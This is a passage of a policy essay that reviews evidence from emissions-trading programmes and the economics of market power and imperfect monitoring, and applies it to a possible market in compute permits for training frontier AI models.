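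The early supply of credits was generous, and total emissions didn't reach the cap until 1999. Credits stayed cheap, so many firms had little immediate reason to install controls. Then California's electricity crisis made the region's power stations run much harder, and they emitted more than their credits allowed. *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?* (Fowlie, Holland and Mansur, 2011) reports that the price of credits rose from about $2,000 a ton in January 2000 to more than $120,000 in March 2001. It also cites evidence that some electricity producers deliberately overpaid for credits because higher costs allowed them to charge more for power.

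In May 2001, the regulator responded to the crisis with a fee and a direct standard. It took 14 power producers out of the market, charged them $15,000 for each ton above their allocation and ordered them to install the best available controls by the end of 2004. Prices were back below $2,000 by 2002, and officials then worried that cheap credits gave firms little incentive to invest. The regulator later cut the supply of credits by another 20 percent, and the power producers returned to the market in 2007.

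If firms had been able to save their surplus credits from the 1990s, they could have used them in 2000, and the price would probably have risen earlier and less sharply. But a large stock of saved credits would also have let firms emit more than the annual cap, even during a smog season.

Fowlie and colleagues tested whether RECLAIM reduced emissions more than the direct standards it replaced would have. They matched its facilities with others elsewhere in California that were in the same industry, had similar past emissions, and were still under direct standards in counties that also failed the federal smog standard. Between 1990–93 and 2004–05, average emissions at RECLAIM facilities fell by about 20 percent relative to the matched facilities. Without matching, total emissions fell by 72 percent among RECLAIM facilities and by 62 percent among the others. RECLAIM's total was therefore about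 a quarter lower than if it had fallen at the others' rate. Some industries had few good matches, and many facilities have gaps in their records. The result also depends on the assumption that Los Angeles would otherwise have tightened its rules at the same pace as the rest of the state.

The extra 20 percent came from a strict cap, not from trading itself. Trading may still have helped indirectly by making a strict cap politically possible. The Los Angeles facilities were supposed to face a steep reduction either way, but their owners fought the standards and accepted the market, perhaps because they expected it to cost them less. Fowlie and colleagues call this explanation plausible but hard to test.

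The shift to trading under RECLAIM did not make poorer or minority neighbourhoods dirtier. Fowlie and colleagues found that the change in emissions did not vary significantly with a neighbourhood's income or ethnic make-up. Mansur and Sheriff, in *Do Pollution Markets Harm Low-Income and Minority Communities?*, compared the programme with a model of the old rules and found that every demographic group gained from trading.

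Meng and Thivierge provide the evidence on cost. Under an efficient division of emissions, the last ton is worth the same to every factory. They could not observe that value, so they inferred it from each factory's revenue per ton emitted, after adjusting for other influences. They then checked whether the spread in these values narrowed once the cap began to bind, compared with factories outside the programme. They estimate that RECLAIM improved the efficiency of the division by 10 percentage points over six years, and that the gain grew by about 2 points a year. The method avoids the circularity they complain about because it does not need cost curves, but it relies on other assumptions that nobody can test, and they describe their finer results as noisy.

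They ran the same test on a summer market for nitrogen oxides in the eastern United States and found no gain. One explanation they offer is that RECLAIM replaced the older standards, whereas the eastern market was added to them. A plant that must install a filter anyway has little left to trade. The same could happen if a government added training permits to existing direct standards for AI developers.

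### The European Union's carbon market

The EU's Emissions Trading System opened in 2005 and is by far the largest of the five. In the period researchers have studied most closely, it covered more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries, accounting for about 45 percent of the EU's emissions and 5 percent of the world's. A plant must surrender one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits.

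The first cap in the EU Emissions Trading System was too loose because governments handed out permits when few of them had accurate data on what plants emitted. The permit price climbed above €30, then halved in April 2006 when the first evidence showed that emissions were below the cap. First-phase permits could not be carried into the second phase, which began in 2008, and by the end of 2007 they were almost worthless. Second-phase permits held at €15 to €20 during the collapse and reached €30 in 2008, then fell after the recession to between €8 and €15 for the rest of the phase.

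Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, used French government records to compare manufacturers covered by the EU Emissions Trading System with similar unregulated firms, before and after the system began in 2005. Relative to the unregulated firms, the regulated firms cut their carbon dioxide emissions by 14 percent in the first phase and 16 percent in the second. The researchers found no loss of output or jobs, and no sign that firms had moved emissions elsewhere by importing more carbon-heavy parts or buying more electricity. The regulated firms had invested in cleaner equipment.

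A 14 percent cut is surprising in a phase when permits became worthless. Colmer and colleagues explain it with a model in which a firm pays once for equipment that also saves energy. A firm that bought the equipment while permits cost €30, or because it expected the second phase to be stricter, would have no reason to remove it after the price fell. This explanation fits the investment data, but it is one of several possibilities.

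The results also differ between countries. Other researchers found that the scheme cut industrial emissions in Norway but not in Germany. It reduced emissions per unit of output in Lithuania but not total emissions, and the findings for Britain conflict. France is the best-documented case but may not be typical.

This evidence is all about emissions, and none of it compares trading with an equally strict uniform standard. Colmer and colleagues argue that cutting a tonne cannot have cost firms more than the highest permit price, about $53 in 2017 dollars, because a firm facing a higher cost would have bought a permit. That ceiling compares well with the cost of many direct regulations. But the price may have been low because the scheme's cap was weak, and cuts are cheaper when fewer are required. They also warn that direct rules can do better when an expensive investment has to come before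 cheaper ones, for example if a factory must be rebuilt before smaller improvements make sense.

The scheme is much stricter in 2026. Since 2019, a reserve created in response to the early surplus has held back permits from auction whenever too many are in circulation. Amendments passed in 2023 require the covered sectors to emit 62 percent less in 2030 than in 2005, and the cap shrinks by 4.3 percent a year until 2027 and by 4.4 percent from 2028. Shipping joined in 2024. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and some other goods have owed a matching charge on the carbon emitted in making them, and the EU has begun to withdraw those industries' free permits. From 2022 to 2025, the price mostly stayed between €50 and €100 a tonne. The market began with worthless permits and is now a serious constraint on emissions, but the EU took well over a decade to correct the first cap.

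### The Fox River in Wisconsin

In 1981, Wisconsin let paper mills and city sewage works on the Fox River trade the right to discharge waste that uses up oxygen as it decays and so suffocates fish. Early estimates put the possible saving at about $7 million a year, but only one trade took place in the first six years.

Robert Hahn explained in *Economic Prescriptions for Environmental Problems* (1989) how the state's rules discouraged trading. The state would not approve a trade made only to save money. Buyers had to show that they needed the permit, so in practice only new plants, expanding plants and plants that had tried and failed to meet their limits could buy. The state had to modify or reissue both parties' permits for each trade. A trade had to last at least a year, but permits ran for only five years, and the buyer had no claim to the rights afterwards. Sellers could not be sure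 how a sale would affect their own next permit.

Oxygen in the river ran lowest at two points, so the state also divided the dischargers into groups around them and allowed no trade that would worsen either point. This left six or seven possible partners in each group, about the number of leading frontier AI developers today. The paper mills competed with one another and may not have wanted to help a rival expand, and the publicly owned sewage works had less reason to care about cost.

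The permits therefore worked as ordinary limits on each plant, with the added expense of setting up a market. The state's rules alone would probably have stopped most trades, so the case does not prove that six or seven traders are too few.

### What the successful markets had in common

The table sets the five programmes against the conditions for cheap trading.

| | Lead | Sulphur dioxide | RECLAIM | EU carbon | Fox River |
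|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible traders | About 250 refineries, later 600 blenders | 61 utilities in the first phase | 392 facilities | Over 12,000 plants | Six or seven per group |
| Costs differed | Yes, between large and small refineries | Yes, but less as clean coal got cheaper | Yes, across many industries | Yes, across many industries | Yes, by early estimates |
| Trading was easy | Yes | Yes in federal law, but state rules discouraged it | Yes, within zones | Yes | No |
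| Regulator could check the quantity | Lead yes, petrol volume less well | Yes, by continuous monitor | Yes | Poorly before 2005, then yes | Yes |
| A unit did the same harm anywhere | Nearly | No | No, so zones limited trade | Yes | No, so groups limited trade |
| Limit was tight | Yes | Yes | From 1999 | Not in the first phase | Not clear |
| Firms could save permits | From 1985 | Yes | No | Not from the first phase into the second | No |
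| Evidence that emissions fell because of the programme | About 36% of the fall came from the refinery rules | No good comparison group | Down about 20% relative to matched facilities | 14–16% for French manufacturers, mixed elsewhere | None |
| Evidence that trading cut costs | Indirect but consistent | None in 1995–96, about $200 million in 2002 | 10-point efficiency gain in factories | No direct comparison | Almost no trading |

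The best evidence that trading saved money comes from the markets for lead, for sulphur dioxide once trading had matured, and from RECLAIM after its cap began to bind. All three had dozens of independent companies or more, whose costs differed for reasons the regulator could not easily have worked out plant by plant. Companies could trade without an official approving the purpose of each deal, the regulator could measure what it had limited, and the limit was tight enough to give permits value.

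Permit markets have worked even where units of pollution did not cause equal harm. The sulphur dioxide market saved money, although people in the East breathed dirtier air than they would have if each plant had kept to its own allowances. RECLAIM improved efficiency without letting firms save permits for later use. But the two sharpest price movements, RECLAIM's spike and the collapse of the EU's first-phase permits, both happened where firms could not save them.

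These markets also took time to develop. The sulphur dioxide market produced no measurable savings in its first two years, RECLAIM's cap did not bind for five years, and the lead market took almost four years to grow from 7 percent of lead used to half.

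## What happens to a permit market with only a few firms?

The permit markets that clearly saved money had dozens of independent companies. A market in frontier training permits might have five, each large enough to move the price. The harm from this market power depends more on who holds the permits at the start than on the number of firms.

### One firm that sets the price

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, modelled a market in which one large firm can move the price and many small ones can't. The large firm decides how many permits to sell or buy, and the small firms then trade at the resulting price. In the earlier example, firms A and B each emit 10 tonnes and have 12 permits between them. A pays *a*² dollars to cut *a* tonnes, and B pays 3*b*² dollars to cut *b* tonnes. Now A sets the price, while B, which stands in for many small firms, takes it as given.

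B buys permits until cutting its next tonne would cost no more than a permit, so the price equals B's marginal cost, 6*b*. Each further permit that A sells spares B a tonne of cutting and lowers the price by $6. If A is selling *x* permits, it takes that loss on all of them, so it stops selling when

6*b* − 6*x* = 2*a*.

The left side is what A earns from selling one more permit, allowing for the fall in price that the sale causes. The right side is what A pays to cut the tonne that the permit would have covered. If A has no reason to trade, *x* is zero and the equation becomes 6*b* = 2*a*. Both firms then have the same marginal cost, which minimizes total cost. This happens only if A starts with four permits, the number it would hold in a competitive market.

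| Permits A starts with | A's trade | Permit price | Tonnes A cuts | Tonnes B cuts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buys 2.3 | $2 | 7.7 | 0.3 | $60 |
| 4 | None | $12 | 6 | 2 | $48 |
| 6 | Sells 1.1 | $17 | 5.1 | 2.9 | $51 |
| 12 | Sells 4.6 | $33 | 2.6 | 5.4 | $95 |

If A starts with six permits, it sells about one, while a competitive seller would sell two. The total cost rises by only $3, and both firms still do better than under the uniform standard, which costs $64. If A starts with all twelve permits, it sells so few that B does most of the cutting, although B's cuts cost three times as much. A then earns a net $142 instead of the $60 it would have made in a competitive market, and the total cost is about 50 percent higher than under the standard. The extra cost grows with the square of the difference between A's starting number and four, the number it would keep in a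 competitive market. It exceeds the whole saving from trading once A starts with more than about 8.7 of the twelve permits, or 72 percent.

A dominant firm therefore badly distorts a permit market only when the government gives it far more or far fewer permits than it will end up using. Even in the worst row of the table, trading is better than not trading, because without it B would have to cut all 10 of its tonnes at a cost of $300.

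The government could fix this by giving A four permits, but it would have to know both firms' costs to choose that number, and a main attraction of trading is that the government doesn't need to know them. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, adds that even a well-informed regulator would face political resistance to adjusting the allocation repeatedly.

When several firms are large, each must start with the right number of permits. Montero shows that Hahn's model becomes unreliable in this case. In one of his examples, two large firms and a tiny fringe of small ones need to trade, but the model predicts that the large firms will barely trade because any sale to the fringe would swing the price. Total cost is twice what it would be if the two large firms bargained with each other, as real companies probably would. In Malueg and Yates's model, all the firms are large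 and submit offers to a central market-maker. Sellers overstate their costs and buyers understate their needs, so too few permits change hands, but trading is still substantial and improves as the number of firms grows. Montero finds this theory weak because slightly different rules for the offers would allow many outcomes, including the competitive one.

He also reviews the American sulphur dioxide market, where four firms received 43 percent of the permits for 1995–99. Two studies found no sign that they manipulated the price. The four were heavy buyers, and a large buyer has trouble holding down the price of permits that firms can save, because small holders expect it to need more later and wait to sell. In a numerical example by Liski and Montero, a dominant firm raises total cost by 28 percent if it starts with the whole stock of saved permits, but by only 7 percent if it starts with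 none.

### Buying permits to shut rivals out

Hahn's large firm cares only about what it pays or earns for permits. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) considers a firm that also competes with the other permit holders for customers. Such a firm can gain by buying more permits than it needs, or selling fewer, because scarcer permits raise its rivals' costs.

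Suppose each permit A keeps from B is worth an extra $14 to A, because A gains customers that B can no longer serve. Start from the ideal allocation, with four permits for A and eight for B. A buys one permit from B for $18. The permit saves A $11 of cutting and brings in the extra $14, so A comes out $7 ahead, but the total cost rises from $48 to $52. The allocation that stopped A from manipulating the permit price doesn't stop it from buying permits to weaken B.

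A rival that loses its permits can often stay in business by controlling its pollution. A power company, for example, can fit filters, which pay for themselves if electricity becomes expensive enough. *The Effect of Market Power in Emission Permit Markets* (Godby, 1997) gives an example where pollution control costs too much. A small firm makes a product for $15 and can sell it for $125, but making it without a permit would cost another $200 in pollution control. The permit is worth $110 to the firm, which is its entire profit, and without one it has to stop producing.

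Godby suggests that a regulator look for two warning signs. One is that a single firm dominates a product market in which many of the permit holders compete, and the other is that a company must operate inside the regulated area to compete in that market. Frontier developers sell similar products to the same customers, and they have no equivalent of a pollution filter that would let them do a large training run without the computing. They can use better algorithms to get more out of fewer operations, and they might be able to train in a country outside the scheme, though enforcement would limit some of these options. Belfield suggests that governments let only developers that accept oversight accumulate the chips for a frontier run. If a developer also needed permits to get the chips, a company that bought up the permits would control who could stay at the frontier.

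Montero doubts that this motive changes trading much. He extends Hahn's model to a large firm that also has power over the price of its product. In his numerical example, the firm raises that price but trades exactly as many permits as before. It holds on to permits to hurt its rivals, but making less of its own product frees permits to sell, and the two effects cancel. The result partly reflects the numbers he chose, but it shows that a regulator could miss market power by looking only at the volume of permit trades.

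### Laboratory markets

Few real permit markets have had a dominant firm, so economists have tested these theories by paying students to run imaginary companies. Most of the experiments use a double auction, in which any participant can post or accept an offer to buy or sell at any time.

Godby ran 12 sessions of ten trading periods each. One student ran a large firm and knew everyone's costs, while ten others ran small firms and knew only their own. In half of the sessions, Godby fixed the price of the firms' product, so the large firm could profit only from the permit price. Trading then achieved most of the possible saving. In the other half, the product's price depended on how much the firms produced, and they had to settle their permit holdings before they knew that price. Here trading did worse than no trading. When the large firm started with the permits, the loss was 1.4 times the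 gain that perfect trading would have brought, and when the small firms started with them, it was 0.4 times. The large firm left at least one permit idle in 22 of the 30 periods in which it started with all the permits.

These losses are smaller than they sound because the possible gain from trading was small. Without trading, the firms achieved 94 percent of the best possible result, so the larger loss was about 8 percent of the total. *Market Power in Laboratory Emission Permit Markets* (Godby, 2002) again found repeated manipulation in markets with a dominant firm and a few small ones.

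Carlén (2002), in *Exclusionary Manipulation of Carbon Permit Markets*, suspected that the order of events had produced this result. Under most emissions schemes, a company can produce first and buy its permits afterwards, as long as it has enough by a deadline. He therefore used the same costs but let students buy permits while they sold electricity and for three minutes afterwards. The market had five small producers, four retailers and one dominant electricity producer, which started with all ten permits. Under the theory of exclusion, the dominant firm would keep nine permits. By the last two periods it kept about six, as a competitive firm would, and the price was close to the competitive level. The market achieved 96 percent of the best possible result, compared with 93 or 94 percent without trading.

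Carlén ran only three sessions, and he changed several things besides the timing, such as telling the students what the market was about and giving them better information on rivals' costs. Letting firms buy permits later also allowed emissions to exceed the cap in four of the 15 periods. A regulator might accept that for carbon dioxide but not for an AI model it considered dangerous, since buying a permit afterwards can't undo the training. Requiring developers to hold a permit before they start training would resemble Godby's design more than Carlén's.

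The Australian state of Victoria considered a market for nitrogen discharged into Port Phillip Bay, where a single sewage company accounted for about 94 percent of the discharges from fixed sources. Cason, Gangadharan and Duke (2002), in *Market Power in Tradable Emission Markets*, tested such a market in 24 sessions with students in Melbourne and Indiana, using estimates of the real costs. Half the sessions had one seller of permits and half had two. In theory, a monopolist would charge 905 experimental dollars and a competitive seller between 391 and 512. Prices fell from period to period and settled at around 516, just above the competitive range, and a second seller made no significant difference. Despite these low prices, the market with one seller captured no more of the possible gains than theory predicts under a monopoly, about 83 percent.

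In another 24 laboratory markets, Muller, Mestelman and colleagues (*Can auctions control market power in emissions trading markets*, 1999) found that single sellers and single buyers often used their market power, buyers more effectively than sellers. They mostly did this by negotiating a different price with each trading partner. Cason and colleagues note that this shifted money between firms but did little harm to efficiency.

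Together, the experiments suggest that concentration reduces the savings from trading but seldom eliminates them, unless permits also determine which firms can compete for customers. They are an unreliable guide to frontier AI, because students in a double auction make dozens of small trades in an hour and learn from each one, while a few developers would probably negotiate a handful of large contracts a year. Cason and colleagues say that bargaining between pairs of firms could give a dominant seller more power, but they didn't test this.

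### Chemical makers and carmakers

The closest real counterpart to a permit market with five developers is the US market in allowances for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which began in 1988. CFCs, used in refrigerators and as solvents, were destroying the ozone layer, and in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 the United States and 22 other countries agreed to halve their use of the main ones by 1998. EPA made the cut through tradable allowances to produce and import them (*Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*). In comments on the scheme, staff at the FTC, the US competition regulator, counted five domestic producers of CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers (FTC 1988).

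Existing companies received the allowances for free. Under the later rules in EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, for example, each firm's share depended on what it had produced or imported in past years, and the total shrank over time. This raised a problem of fairness, because when the government halves the supply of a useful chemical, its price rises, and companies with free allowances keep the increase. The cap had the same effect on prices as an illegal cartel of five producers agreeing to halve output, though it served a better purpose.

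Hembra (1989), an official at Congress's auditing agency, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency's lawyers had examined whether the EPA could capture these windfall profits. Later that year Congress passed an excise tax instead. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR) reports that the rate for each chemical was proportional to the damage it did to the ozone layer. Importers paid the tax and exporters got it back, so American firms did not lose out to foreign ones. The tax raised $360 million in 1990 and over $1 billion in 1994.

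According to Hoerner, the tax also cut production well below what the Montreal Protocol required. Once output was below the cap, the allowances would not have limited any producer, and the tax would have caused the further cuts. The case shows that a government can run a permit scheme with five producers, but it is weak evidence that trading among them saved money.

In 2020, Congress adopted a similar design for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. The law cuts their production and import by 85 percent by 2036. The EPA again gives most allowances free to established companies, but it set some aside for newcomers. The law requires each transfer between companies to slightly reduce the total number of allowances, which works as a small tax on trading.

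American fuel-economy and greenhouse-gas rules let a carmaker that beat its target sell credits to a rival that missed. Fiat Chrysler bought large numbers of them, some from Tesla, which earned $1.58 billion from regulatory credits of all kinds in 2020, more than twice its net profit that year. Rivalry didn't stop Tesla from selling, but Tesla had credits to spare because it made only electric cars, and selling them didn't reduce the number of cars it could make. An AI developer that sold a training permit would have to shrink its own research. Fiat Chrysler could also pay a fine instead of buying fuel-economy credits, so nobody could have shut it out of the car market by hoarding them. In 2025 Congress cut that fine to zero, which left carmakers with no reason to buy fuel-economy credits.

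### Would a developer sell to its rival?

If a government handed out training permits in proportion to each company's total computing power at the end of 2025, OpenAI would get about 28 percent of the permits going to the five leading developers and SpaceXAI 10 percent. The top four would hold 90 percent, about twice the share of the four largest firms in the sulphur market. A firm's size matters less than the gap between its allocation and its final needs. Anthropic puts most of its computing into research and training, so it would probably start with too few permits and want to buy more. SpaceXAI rents some of its chips to competitors, which suggests that it gives up less by training less, so it would be a likely seller. Allocating permits by past training compute would favour Anthropic and might make it a seller. Without estimates of the developers' marginal costs, a regulator couldn't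 find the allocation that Hahn's model recommends.

Companies in a race may still sell permits to each other, though people often assume they would refuse. In the earlier example, A and B have six permits each, A's next tonne costs $9 to cut, and one more permit would save B $21. If that permit would also let B take $20 of business from A, A would want at least $29 for it and B would pay up to $41. The sale still goes through, because B gains the same $20 that A loses, which raises A's minimum price and B's maximum price equally.

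With five developers, a sale becomes more likely. If B would take the $20 of extra business equally from its four rivals, A loses only $5 and will accept anything above $14. The other three lose $15 between them and have no say in the sale. A and B would also make too many trades. In the competitive market, a third sale wasn't worthwhile because it would have cost A $13 and saved B only $9. With the extra business included, A asks for $18 and B can offer $29, so the third sale goes ahead. Each developer could reason that the leader will buy from somebody, so it may as well be the seller. Permits would then tend to collect with whichever company gained most from being ahead, as they would under exclusion.

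Sales would fail if the seller lost more than the buyer gained. This could happen if customers captured part of the benefit of a stronger model through lower prices, leaving the buyer unable to fully compensate the seller. A developer might also believe that the first company to build a much more capable system will win everything, in which case no ordinary payment would be enough. SpaceX's chip rentals to Anthropic and Google show that companies will at least sometimes supply their rivals for money. They are weaker evidence about permits, because Anthropic and Google could have found chips elsewhere, whereas under a cap a refusal to sell permits would hold a rival back.

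### Auctions, holding limits and a public seller

An auction means politicians don't decide who gets the first permits, but a simple auction doesn't remove market power. Suppose the government sells the twelve permits at a single price to A and B. If both bid honestly, the price is $12, A buys four permits and its total bill is $84. Montero points out that a large firm can do better by staying out of the auction and buying afterwards. If B buys all twelve, A can then get 2.3 of them for less than $2 each, as in the top row of the table, and its bill falls to about $63. The total cost of cutting rises from $48 to $60. B would bid no more than it expected to get on resale, so the government would collect about $21 instead of $144.

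Montero's solution is to refund part of each firm's payment, so that it pays only for the cost its permits impose on others. In the example, A's four permits force B to cut two tonnes at a cost of $12, so A pays $12. B's eight permits force A to cut six tonnes at a cost of $36, so B pays $36. Neither can gain by lying about its costs. Montero applied the method to two sewage works and three pulp mills on the Bío-Bío River in Chile, a market of the size considered here. On estimated costs, a uniform standard would have cost them $11.7 million a year. Under the auction, they would have spent $3.8 million on reducing pollution and $2.5 million on permits, and the government could refund most of the permit payments.

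No regulator appears to have tried this method on frontier-scale companies, and it has a limit that matters more for them than for pulp mills. It gives permits to the firm that values them most, and that value includes the benefit of keeping them from a competitor. If A again gains $14 for each permit B doesn't get, A wins 5.75 permits instead of four by bidding honestly, and the total cost rises to about $60. If both firms gain equally from hurting each other, the extra amounts they bid cancel out, but they wouldn't between an established developer with a large business to protect and a newcomer with none.

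A holding limit, which caps the share of permits any company can own, prevents the worst case in Hahn's model, where one firm starts with all the permits. The right share is hard to choose. In the example, the cheapest outcome has B using two thirds of the permits, so a limit of one half would block every trade and bring the cost back to $64. With five developers, a limit of 20 percent is the same as a uniform standard, so the limit would have to be well above that to leave room for trade. It would also have to count permits held by a developer's affiliates and by cloud companies that train on its behalf.

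Permits that expire stop a company from building up a stockpile over several years, but not from hoarding within a year. The permits in Godby's experiments lasted for a single period, and the dominant firm still left some unused. Expiry also leaves firms without saved permits to soften a price spike like RECLAIM's. Requiring firms to return unused permits to the regulator partway through the year would help, although a developer could avoid this by using up its permits on computations of little value.

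A public seller deals with exclusion more directly. The government keeps part of the cap in reserve and sells it at a published price to any developer that meets the safety rules, with a portion for newcomers, as the EPA did for HFCs. A company that tried to corner the market would have to buy out the reserve too, and a developer that needed a permit wouldn't have to rely on a rival to sell it one. The reserve must come out of the cap, since extra permits would loosen the limit whenever the price rose. It must also be large, because five developers could soon exhaust a small one. If the government sold every permit this way and bought back the unused ones, developers would have no need to trade with each other, and the scheme would work much like a tax. Godby regards a tax as possibly the only alternative where firms can manipulate the permit price, because no firm can move a price the government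 sets.

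## Which works better when the regulator cannot observe the harm?

A public seller or a well-designed auction can restrain a dominant developer, but the government still has to count what it sells. It can count computing operations, but it can't measure the danger it wants to limit. Economists studying air pollution found that the same problem can reverse the usual ranking of permits and standards.

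Montero (2004), in *Pollution Markets with Imperfectly Observed Emissions*, analysed an industry in which the regulator can see each firm's pollution-control equipment but neither its output nor its emissions. Continuous monitors solve this problem at large power stations but cost too much for hundreds of small boilers. The regulator can't rely on firms to report their output, because they would understate it whenever that was profitable. It therefore has to base its rule on the equipment.

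Under a direct standard, every firm installs equipment that removes the same share of its pollution. Under a permit scheme, each firm needs permits for its proxy emissions, which are the share of pollution its equipment lets through multiplied by an output level that the regulator assumes is the same for every firm. The assumed level doesn't matter, because the regulator can adjust the number of permits to match. Neither approach achieves the ideal result, even if the regulator knows every firm's costs, because a single rule about equipment can't control both how cleanly a firm produces and how much it produces.

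### How trading can raise emissions

Suppose two boilers are the same size. Without filters, one runs all day and emits 20 tonnes a year, while the other runs occasionally and emits 4. The inspector knows their size but not their hours, so he counts 20 tonnes for each. A standard that halves both emission rates reduces actual emissions to 10 + 2 = 12 tonnes. An equally strict permit scheme would give each owner permits for 10 tonnes.

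Halving the rate costs the owner of the busy boiler $60 and the owner of the idle one $20. The owner of the idle boiler can remove all its pollution for $40. He does so and sells his ten permits to the owner of the busy boiler, who then runs it without a filter. The inspector counts 20 tonnes, as under the standard, but true emissions rise from 12 tonnes to 20. Trading saves $40 and adds 8 tonnes, so it is worthwhile only if a tonne does less than $5 of harm.

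If the busy boiler were the cheaper one to clean, its owner would sell permits, and true emissions would fall to 4 tonnes. Permits would then be better on both cost and pollution. The result depends on whether the firms that produce most also have high cleanup costs.

Trading can also raise emissions because the equipment changes how much a firm produces. Suppose two identical boilers each emit a kilogram an hour without a filter. Filters make every hour of operation more expensive, so an owner runs his boiler for 12 hours a day with no filter, 10 with one that removes half the pollution and 8 with one that removes all of it. Under a standard that requires the half filter, the two boilers emit 10 kilograms a day. If one owner instead fits the full filter and sells his permits to the other, they emit 12. The boilers still run for 20 hours between them, but two of those hours have moved from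 the clean boiler to the dirty one. If the equipment made each hour cheaper, trading would reduce emissions.

An earlier working paper by Montero, in *Trading quasi-emission permits*, puts the whole comparison in one line. Let *x* be the share of pollution a firm removes and *q* its output. The gain per firm from using the best permit scheme instead of the best standard is

*K* × Var(*x*) + *h* × Cov(*x*, *q*).

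*K* is positive and depends on how quickly firms' costs rise, and *h* is the harm per tonne. The variance of *x* is large when firms choose very different amounts of cleaning, which is when trading saves most. The covariance is positive if the firms that clean most also produce most, and negative if they produce least. In the two boiler examples it is −4 and −1 per boiler, which accounts for the extra 8 tonnes and 2 kilograms. Trading never raises the cost of compliance in this model, so a standard can do better only when the covariance is negative and the harm per tonne is large enough to outweigh the saving. If all firms are alike, both terms are zero and the choice makes no difference.

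Montero also tested a mix, in which every firm must meet a minimum standard and may trade permits beyond it. He used invented numbers to compare the three policies' net benefit to society.

| Assumptions about the firms | Permits against a standard | The best mix against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning raises output, and firms that produce cheaply also clean cheaply | 33% better | No gain |
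| Cleaning lowers output, and firms that produce cheaply also clean cheaply | 17% better | 2% better |
| Cleaning lowers output, and firms that produce cheaply find cleaning expensive | 8% worse | 3% better |

The gains from mixing look small, but a regulator might still want a mix because, as the last row shows, a government that wrongly chose permits alone would do about 10 percent worse. The minimum in that case was a little over half as strict as the standard would have been on its own. Across the cases he considered, the best mix was often permits alone, because a minimum would only force the firms with the highest costs to do more. It was almost never the standard alone.

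Montero adds that the argument also applies to a market in which the regulator can measure emissions perfectly but can't easily see that some sources do more harm than others. If permits are likely to move from less harmful sources to more harmful ones, he suggests letting firms trade freely as long as none emits more than a fixed maximum. A government is in a similar position if it can count a developer's operations but can't tell how dangerous they are.

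### Santiago's boilers

A market in Santiago, Chile, prompted the model. A 1992 decree covered about 600 industrial boilers, ovens and large heaters that emitted particulates, the soot and dust that had made the city's winters unhealthy. *A Market-Based Environmental Policy Experiment in Chile* (Montero, Sanchez and Katz, 2002) describes the rules. Once a year, the regulator measured the concentration of particulates in each source's exhaust and the maximum flow of gas, then multiplied the two to calculate how much the source could emit if it ran around the clock. Existing owners received free permits for 64 percent of the total capacity to emit, while newcomers had to buy theirs. Every source also had to stay below a concentration of 112 milligrams per cubic metre, so the city in effect combined tradable permits with a direct standard.

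In *Trading quasi-emission permits*, Montero used records from 407 sources from 1996 to 1999 to check whether trading had raised emissions. He could do this because owners reported their hours of operation, which they had no reason to misreport because the hours didn't affect their permits. Sources that cleaned up more ran more afterward, but sources that had been busiest beforehand were less likely to clean up. These effects cancelled, so the covariance between cleaning and use was roughly zero. He concluded that permits had led to about the same emissions as an equivalent standard at a lower cost.

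The test is poor evidence of how owners would respond to a permit price that constrained them. Cheap natural gas from Argentina reached the city in 1997, and Montero and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the permit scheme had made owners more likely to switch to it. The covariance therefore mostly reflects which owners could profit from switching to gas.

Measuring capacity instead of emissions also removed some incentives to cut emissions. Coria and Sterner (2008), in *Tradable Permits in Developing Countries*, report that the regulator treated a boiler that could burn two fuels as always burning the dirtier one, so its owner gained nothing in permits by using the cleaner fuel more often. The regulator had also issued permits as though boilers ran 24 hours a day, when the average was about 18, so there were too many permits from the start.

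There was little trading. In the year from December 1996, prices were three to four times the $4,602 that Montero and colleagues calculated for a market without friction, and the volume of approved trades was 9 percent of that predicted. Officials had to approve every trade, even between two boilers with the same owner, and Coria and Sterner estimated the average wait at more than 20 months. About three quarters of the trades approved by 2007 were within a single firm.

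The scheme did help the regulator identify the sources it was regulating. The regulator's 1993 records lacked 85 sources that were already operating, and most of their owners came forward to claim free permits. But free permits also attracted false claims. Of the 563 existing sources in the 1993 records, only 415 proved eligible, because the others had closed, appeared twice or were listed by mistake. A government that gave out training permits according to past compute could likewise expect both prompt declarations and inflated ones.

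### Compute as a stand-in for danger

A regulator of frontier AI can see a developer's compute and safeguards but has only a rough idea of how dangerous the developer's models are. It can observe compute, as it can observe a boiler's size, but not how much capability the developer gets out of each operation, which corresponds to the hours the boiler runs.

In Santiago, a busy boiler might have been either cheap or expensive to clean. For AI, the price a developer will pay for permits and the risk it creates are more likely to rise together, because both depend on how good its methods are. A developer with better methods gets a stronger model from the same number of operations, so it will pay more for permits. If danger rises with capability, each permit it buys adds more danger than the seller would have created with it. Trading would then raise the total risk while total compute stayed at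 the cap, as it did with the idle boiler's permits.

This could be wrong if the developers with the best methods also have the best safeguards. Selling permits to a company that tests its models thoroughly and guards them against theft might reduce the risk. Nobody has measured how closely good methods and good safeguards go together, and with five leading developers, a single large purchase could determine whether trading raises or lowers the risk. A regulator that can't predict this has good reason to prefer Montero's mix of permits and standards to permits alone. For AI, that would mean minimum safeguards for every developer that trains at the frontier, a ceiling on the compute any one of them may use, and trading within those limits. Risk-weighted permits, which would charge riskier developers more for compute, address the same problem, but only if someone can assess the risk.

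### How compute drifts from capability

Unlike a boiler's capacity, which stays the same from one year to the next, the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing, because developers can improve models in ways that don't show up in a count of training operations.

Better methods are the most obvious way for capability to rise under a fixed compute cap. Suppose improvements in algorithms and data halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a cap of 10^27 operations would allow a model that would have needed 8 × 10^27 when the law passed. The government would have to halve the cap every year to hold capability constant. GPT-5 may be a real example, since its final training run was apparently smaller than GPT-4.5's.

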